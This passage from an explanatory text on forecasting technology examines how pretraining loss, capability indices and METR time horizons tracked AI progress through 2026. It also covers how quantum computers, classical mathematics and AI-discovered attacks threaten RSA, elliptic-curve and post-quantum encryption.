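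Farmer and Lafond show how to use both kinds of evidence. They imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar power in 2013 and does not get cheaper. If solar costs fall by 10% a year, the two costs become equal after ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11 years, so solar power has an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. Until then, the lower of the two prices stays constant, and afterwards it falls at solar power's rate. A forecaster can repeat the calculation for wind, nuclear power and any other source with a cost record, then take the cheapest in each year. This forecast leaves out any technology too new to have a record.

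## Pretraining loss and capability indices for language models

Pretraining loss is probably the most predictable trend in AI, but unlike the price of a solar panel, it does not matter to buyers in itself. Nobody pays for a model just to guess the next word slightly better. Forecasters follow it because they expect useful abilities to improve as it falls. It is a route-specific measure, since it matters only if advanced AI comes from models that predict text.

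To measure loss, researchers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

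### What the scaling laws predicted

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes. Loss fell along smooth curves as they added data, computing power or parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For training compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, they found

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount. Some of the curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

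Kaplan's team also worked out how developers should divide additional compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 was close to this advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that such models were much too large for their data. The earlier team had judged short training runs by looking at longer ones partway through, which made the short runs look worse than they would have been with settings of their own. Hoffmann's team matched the settings to the length of each run and fitted

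loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. In this version, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much data, using about the same amount of compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most tests of ability.

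The 2020 laws were right that loss would keep falling predictably, but wrong about how to lower it with the least compute. The correction also made the supply of text a more urgent limit, because a hundredfold increase in compute now called for ten times as much text instead of about 3.5 times as much.

### From loss to abilities

OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had used this method to accurately predict the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but wrote that some other abilities were hard to predict. One test asked whether a past bet had been a good decision, given the odds at the time. Larger models had been doing worse on this test because they judged the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

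OpenAI's staff did not claim to understand the connection either. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote one of them saying that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

Arithmetic partly explains why a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in capability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. The average loss on those steps falls by 0.05 with the first improvement and 0.04 with the second, but the second raises the success rate almost twice as much. Loss is also averaged over every token, including brackets and common words that older models already predicted well, so a large improvement on a few difficult tokens can be valuable and barely change the average.

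Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Chinchilla a score of 111 and Gopher 104 on the current scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A difference of about 0.06 in predicted loss went with a difference of seven index points, though the uncertainty on each score is larger than seven points. Nobody could have derived this conversion from loss to index points from a scaling law in advance.

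### The stall that people reported in late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

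By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that o1 and the first version of its successor, o3, were GPT-4o with further training. If so, OpenAI made them much more capable than GPT-4o without any new pretraining.

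On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. It then rose 9 points between April and September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller reasoning model, o1-mini. It rose another 6 points when the full o1 followed in December. People who described a stall in November were broadly right about pretraining at OpenAI, but wrong if they meant AI in general. Sutskever told Reuters that researchers were looking for the next thing to scale, so he was not claiming that AI in general had stalled.

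### OpenAI's loss series

Outsiders could only guess at these companies' losses until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. Pachocki proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress and as part of voluntary limits on development.

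overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. After that, very little happened for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. Then the loss fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

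These numbers look small because they are logarithms. A loss of 0.91 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was 40%. At 0.76, the lowest loss that overfeed.news reports, the geometric mean is 47%.

Raschka thinks the series confirms that pretraining never plateaued. Mowshowitz concludes from it that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Both can be right. GPT-4.5 was larger and reached a lower loss, so scaling still worked, but OpenAI kept building its main products from models with losses close to GPT-4's. Larger models cost more to run, and for a while RL probably gave more improvement for the same money.

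OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 in 2026. Extrapolating the old trend of a 0.022 fall per year, from about 0.90 at the end of 2025, would have predicted that loss in about 2032.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" it. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that gives the next token a probability of p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. A loss of 0.91 nats per token corresponds to 1.3 bits, and 0.76 to 1.1 bits. To compress text further, a model has to learn more of the patterns behind it, so loss can track this learning without anyone choosing a list of abilities to test.

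Pachocki also links particular losses to particular abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the rate since February 2026, but it would take almost three years at the earlier rate.

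Pachocki published the first link after the fact, which is a weakness. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but it is vague unless OpenAI says what would count as transformative.

### Models with similar losses and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss leaves out RL, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

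oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he used, which include scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's published scores provide a check.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
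| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

Reasoning training may not account for all of o3's gain. The AI Futures Project thinks that the o3 released in April 2025 was built on GPT-4.1, a newer and cheaper model than GPT-4o. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.1 a score of 137, about halfway between GPT-4o and o3. If this is right, about half of the improvement came before the reasoning training, from changes that hardly affected the loss.

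Kaplan chose examples that suit his argument, so a broader test is useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index from each model's release date and its base model's loss. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal losses, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open model's score rose, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

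Pretraining loss therefore reflected only roughly half of the progress in these models, and almost none of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, although their pretraining losses differ little. Ivanov warns that the result for open models may not apply to the leading companies, and OpenAI's record suggests that the share of progress reflected in loss varies greatly over time.

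### Tokenizers, test data and other distortions

Even as a measure of pretraining alone, loss depends on choices unrelated to ability, such as the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90. The losses per token are then 0.90 and 1.00. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the published series does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer generally produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected series might make the models after GPT-4 look slightly worse than they were.

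The choice of text matters too. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that OpenAI measured loss on code while newer models train more heavily on code, so the fall in 2026 may partly reflect this change in training data. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because the results for the open models were nearly the same whether loss was measured on web pages, code or other material, after a correction for their tokenizers.

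Ord also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains much. All the models were tested on the same text, so comparing them cancels out some of the chance error, but models trained on similar material may still score misleadingly well on a small sample of one company's code.

These problems become worse if companies have a reason to influence the reported loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z but might still be extremely capable. Kaplan warns that the mix of training data and the format of the test can change the measured loss. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Loss is still useful for comparing successive models from one developer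 if the tokenizer and test set stay the same.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Capability measures include the effects of reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Epoch AI used four of them to test whether progress had accelerated: its own index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a finite date. It scored each curve mainly on how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

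Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted the first three measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact form. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Recent RL has not focused on that benchmark's restricted conditions, which may explain the difference, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models.

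A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that growth on its index increased by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in time horizons increased by 40% in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview. Either reasoning models were not the only cause, or the date is imprecise, as might be expected with so few leading models to fit.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the time horizons of models released from 2024 onwards doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

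Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared METR's measurements of seven models on the original tasks and on their first revision. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8, a change much too small to explain a doubling time of 3.6 months. The estimate of 1.2 is also uncertain, with a range of 1.02 to 1.39, because it is based on only seven models.

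Anthropic's internal index also rose faster in 2026. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's earlier trend as 13.6 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

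METR attributes most of the continued speed-up to AI doing AI research. If that is correct, a straight line through past scores will probably underestimate future scores, because each improvement helps produce the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI must make Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive to double the company's overall rate of progress.

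### Capability scores have no natural unit

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no capability measure can show whether AI is accelerating. A measure could do so only if one extra point meant the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming.

METR's time horizon data can't settle whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm, because both describe the same results. METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed a few months later. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that single update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. If ability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, exponential growth in the horizon means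 linear growth in ability.

Epoch AI's index has a similar problem, because the distances between its scores depend on the assumption that results on every benchmark follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. The essay finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index scores and their rank order. The order of the models is therefore much better established than the distances between them.

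The essay also offers a different explanation for the acceleration of 2024. METR's original collection combined very short software actions with much longer tasks. As in the 20-step task, a small gain in reliability on single actions produces a large gain on long tasks. METR's graph would therefore bend upwards when models began to pass the longer tasks, in about 2024, even if their reliability on single actions improved steadily.

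Similarly, many of the benchmarks added to Epoch AI's index since then test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. They separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. When the mix of tests shifts towards what new models do best, the index can rise faster than their general ability. This explanation also fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, a single benchmark whose composition did not change in this way.

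This is a plausible explanation for the bend in the graphs, but not for the gains from reasoning. o1 beat GPT-4o on the same tests, so a new mix of tests can't be the reason for its higher scores. By late 2026 models had also settled famous open problems that no benchmark designer had selected. Most of these problems were in mathematics, which suits RL, so they are weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

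A route-agnostic measure is therefore only partly independent of the route. Any system could in principle take the tests, however it works, but people write tests that current models almost pass, and companies train their models on similar problems. Tests also become too easy as models improve, as METR's older tasks did in 2026, and each replacement raises Costa's problem of joining two scales.

Forecasters also rely heavily on one organisation. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, too few to test how well one predicts the other. None of the 35 open models had a time horizon, and none of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate.

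### The plateau predicted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data were at least as consistent with a coming plateau as with exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

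The curve soon proved too low. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Models from mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The newest model in the paper's data came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and had a horizon of almost five hours.

The fitting method caused part of the problem. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons determined most of the curve. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made comparisons between the two fits unfair.

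Their second model separates two routes to improvement. It multiplies the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning and lets each follow its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast nearly matched METR's until July 2026 and then flattened.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Improvement in base models was already slowing after November 2024 | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times as fast from February 2026 |
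| Time horizons would level off after July 2026 | METR still put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026 |

The first row is not an exact test, because Ge and colleagues inferred base ability from time horizons rather than loss. Even METR's seven-month doubling trend looks slow in retrospect. Starting from a five-hour time horizon in November 2025, it gives about 16 hours a year later, but METR measured 27 hours on its newer tasks.

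The researchers did say that their plateau assumed no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. A defender could count the pretraining gains of 2026 as such a breakthrough, but that would make the forecast hard to refute. The researchers presented their model as a plausible alternative and asked others to check both forecasts as data came in. Their description of the past holds up better, since OpenAI's loss series fits their account that base models had almost stopped improving by 2024 and that reasoning took over as the main source of progress.

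### What a forecaster could have concluded

A forecaster who had somehow had all three measures at each date would have received conflicting advice.

| Date | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Epoch AI's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Down 0.08 since GPT-3.5 | Up 7 points in a year | About 5 minutes, doubling every 7 months |
| November 2024 | Almost unchanged since GPT-4 | Up 11 points since GPT-4, 9 of them since April 2024 | 20 to 30 minutes, slightly below the earlier trend |
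| January 2026 | Still close to GPT-4's | Up 28 points since GPT-4, about 17 a year since April 2024 | About 5 hours, well above the earlier trend |

In 2023 all three measures pointed to further progress. The capability measures could also be used to forecast progress by a given date, but those forecasts were too low. At 7 points a year, the best index score would have been about 145 in November 2025, but it was 154. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been about two hours that month, less than half the actual figure.

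In late 2024, loss would have been the most misleading of the three, because it suggested a stall just as reasoning models arrived. The index suggested that progress was continuing, but the forecast depended on where the trend line started. A line from GPT-4 to o1-mini, the best model by then, reaches 145 by November 2025, while a line to o1-mini from April 2024 reaches 162. The actual score was 154. Choosing between the lines meant judging whether a new method had changed the trend, and there were too few models to tell from the scores alone.

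By January 2026, the index and the time horizon both suggested rapid progress, which continued. Pretraining loss showed no sign of the fall that began a few weeks later.

Actual forecasters in November 2024 had less data. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, Epoch AI's index followed later that year, and OpenAI's losses stayed private until November 2026. But forecasters had enough evidence to doubt a general stall. OpenAI had already reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

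One advantage of loss is that people inside a company know it as soon as pretraining ends, before RL and before anyone tests the finished model. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have seen the 2026 improvement in their own losses before it appeared in any public index, though they would still have had to guess which abilities it would bring.

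## Breaking encryption with quantum computers or with new mathematics

Anyone who protects secret data has to forecast when an attacker will be able to read it. Since the 1990s, most planners have focused on one route, a large quantum computer. A better mathematical method on an ordinary computer could break the same encryption, and in 2026 AI models began to find better methods.

### Why a quantum computer would break RSA

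Public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but an attacker who has only the product must factor it to get the private key. For the usual key of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, no published method can factor the product on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Many newer systems rely on a different problem, involving elliptic curves, that is also easy in one direction and seems hard in the other.

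Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have looked for fast methods and failed.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six repeat. Half the pattern's length is three, and 2^3 is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer can process a combination of enormously many powers at once, and Shor's method makes them interfere so that a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length.

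### The qubit clock

Quantum computers store information in qubits, and existing qubits make errors too often for a long calculation. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. Planners used this to forecast that RSA would become unsafe in the year when the number of qubits available reached the number required to break it.

This is the usual inequality of a route forecast, but the requirement is better founded than most because researchers know Shor's method and can count the qubits and operations it would use. The count still depends on the best design anyone has found. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million physical qubits were needed. Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million.

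| | 2019 design | 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | Under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | About 6,200 | About 1,400 |
| Main logical operations | 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Time | 8 hours | Under a week |

Both designs assume hardware that makes about one error per thousand operations, so better methods alone cut the number of qubits needed about twentyfold. The newer design saves qubits by doing more operations and taking longer.

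A forecaster who treated the 2019 requirement of 20 million qubits as fixed would have been much too relaxed. Google's Sycamore processor had 53 working qubits that year. If that number doubled every two years, it would reach 20 million in 2056. But the requirement halved about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025. If both trends continued, the number of qubits would meet the requirement around 2034. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for AI was too late partly for the same reason.

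The 2034 date is only an illustration, because the number of qubits needed may stop falling and a count of qubits does not measure their quality. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms that could serve as qubits, but have computed with only hundreds.

Results from quantum computers are even less informative. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, reports that the largest number quantum hardware has factored with Shor's method is 21. A machine with half the necessary qubits cannot recover half of an RSA key, so this record may barely rise until shortly before RSA fails. Until then, as with brain emulation, progress along the expected route is almost the only evidence.

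### The migration timetable

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

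*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describe the deadlines governments set for the switch.

| Set by | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | RSA and elliptic curves | Discouraged from 2030, disallowed from 2035 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
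| The same order | Digital signatures in those systems | 2031 |
| The same order | All US government agencies' systems | 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so these dates do not mean that officials expect a suitable quantum computer by 2030. If a hospital takes five years to upgrade and its records must stay private for another 15, a machine that arrives within 20 years is already a problem.

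### Breaks on ordinary computers

In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke two of NIST's candidates for post-quantum cryptography. Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, broke the smallest proposed version of Rainbow, a signature scheme, over a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the University of Leuven broke the smallest version of SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both attacks exploited mathematical structure that others had missed during years of public study, and they needed very little computing power.

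In 2026 an AI model similarly weakened HAWK, another candidate for signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with a human researcher, found a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. CyberScoop reported that this halves the effective strength of a key.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and an attack on a key with k bits of security takes about 2^k steps. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Users could restore the old strength by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

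The attack also worked in practice on a weakened test version. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that it took 3 hours 42 minutes on an ordinary 96-core server. The attack still could not break full-size keys, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme anyway. Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter, notes that the withdrawal came 17 hours after the public announcement, although Anthropic had told the designers in June. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

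### Faster factoring of RSA numbers

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 came from engineering and required no new mathematics. RSA's inventors had published challenge numbers in 1991, and by 2020 the largest one factored was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, then factored an 896-bit number with Claude and idle GPUs.

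Claude helped Weis adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs ran at once. The 2020 record took 2,700 years of processor-core time, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a GPU does far more work per second than a core.

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number by the same method. If the computing power available to an attacker doubled every two years, that gap would take about 70 years to close.

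### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on some lattice problems of the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. An unreleased Claude model found it. The attack would need a large quantum computer, so nobody has run it.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, issued its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks after receiving the results. The panel found that the attack does not break the standards because it is faster than older attacks only for lattices much larger than those in use. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

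| Lattice size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1280 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 steps | 2^3920 steps |

At the smaller size, the new attack is far too slow to use. At the larger size, it is much faster than the old one, but neither attack could be carried out in practice. The standards build their keys from pieces of size 256. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way.

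The result still matters because it exploits the regular structure that makes these lattices efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. Cryptographers had often assumed that structured lattices were as hard to break as unstructured ones, but that assumption now looks less safe. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will affect real keys.

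Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are, and the computation they require grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

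### The findings that remain secret

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement about a different problem. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their migration at once.

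Anthropic (2026) gave a few more details in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not named the vulnerable systems or published the methods, the resources an attack would need or the exact dates of discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

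Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used encryption software, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that somebody has found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for systems with these curves but accepted larger curves and RSA as stopgaps. He also reasons that a new quantum algorithm would hardly be an urgent threat without progress in quantum hardware, and the NSA did not mention any.

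*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", which to cryptographers means that it can be attacked faster than expected. But *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure. Valsorda's explanation is plausible, but nobody who knows the details has confirmed it publicly.

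### The cheapest known attack

The cost of the cheapest known attack on a given key measures progress in breaking encryption by any route, whether the attack uses a quantum computer, an ordinary one or both. This measure puts all of these results on one scale.

| Target | Computer the attack needs | Effect on the cheapest published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, 2022 | Ordinary | Fell to a weekend on a laptop |
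| SIKE, 2022 | Ordinary | Fell to about an hour on one core |
| HAWK, July 2026 | Ordinary | Strength in bits halved |
| 896-bit RSA, September 2026 | Ordinary | Fell to about 30 GPU-years |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, November 2026 | Quantum | No change at the key sizes in use |
| Undisclosed, December 2026 | Not public | Not public |

None of the attacks that anyone has run on these systems used a quantum computer. The qubit clock therefore gave no warning of them.

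Estimates of the computation needed for the best known attack did not give much warning either. An attack published in 2020 had already reduced Rainbow's estimated strength, which was a reason for caution, but SIKE looked safe until the month it failed. The estimate for HAWK changed only when Claude found the symmetry. If the undisclosed weakness is in elliptic curves, the published estimates for attacking them also remained reassuringly high until the announcement.

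This measure gives little warning because the most efficient known attack is only an upper limit on how hard a key is to break. A more efficient attack may exist undiscovered, and years without improvement could mean either that the problem is hard or that too few people have worked on it. The measure is much better for forecasting steady engineering than new ideas. The RSA record rose by 67 bits between 2020 and 2026. At that rate it would reach 2,048 bits in about 2140, but a quantum computer or one good idea could make 2,048-bit keys breakable much sooner.

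A forecast based on known attacks can also include only those the forecaster knows about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, had already found the weaknesses that the AI companies reported. Only people with access to classified information can answer. A forecaster who relies on published attacks is in much the same position as an analyst watching a country that hides its weapons programme.

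The ability of AI models to find attacks was probably a better warning sign in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers released on 20 July. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of its easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength schemes in its second tier. The benchmark was released eight days before the public learned about HAWK, but Anthropic had known of that attack since at least June. Forecasters also could not tell from scores like these which widely used system would turn out to be weak, or when.

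Some experts had warned more specifically about lattices. The cr.yp.to blog (June 2026) argued that no expert would still recommend ideal lattices, a highly structured type, as a foundation for security. The November attack supports that general concern about structure, although it does not break the standards. However, a planner who abandoned every system that some expert distrusted would have very few left.

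### What the migration protects against

The migration to post-quantum encryption also helps if ordinary computers can break elliptic curves or RSA, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic by December 2026. Forecasts of qubit progress were the main reason to start this work years in advance, so they were useful even though the first urgent threat may not have come from quantum computers.

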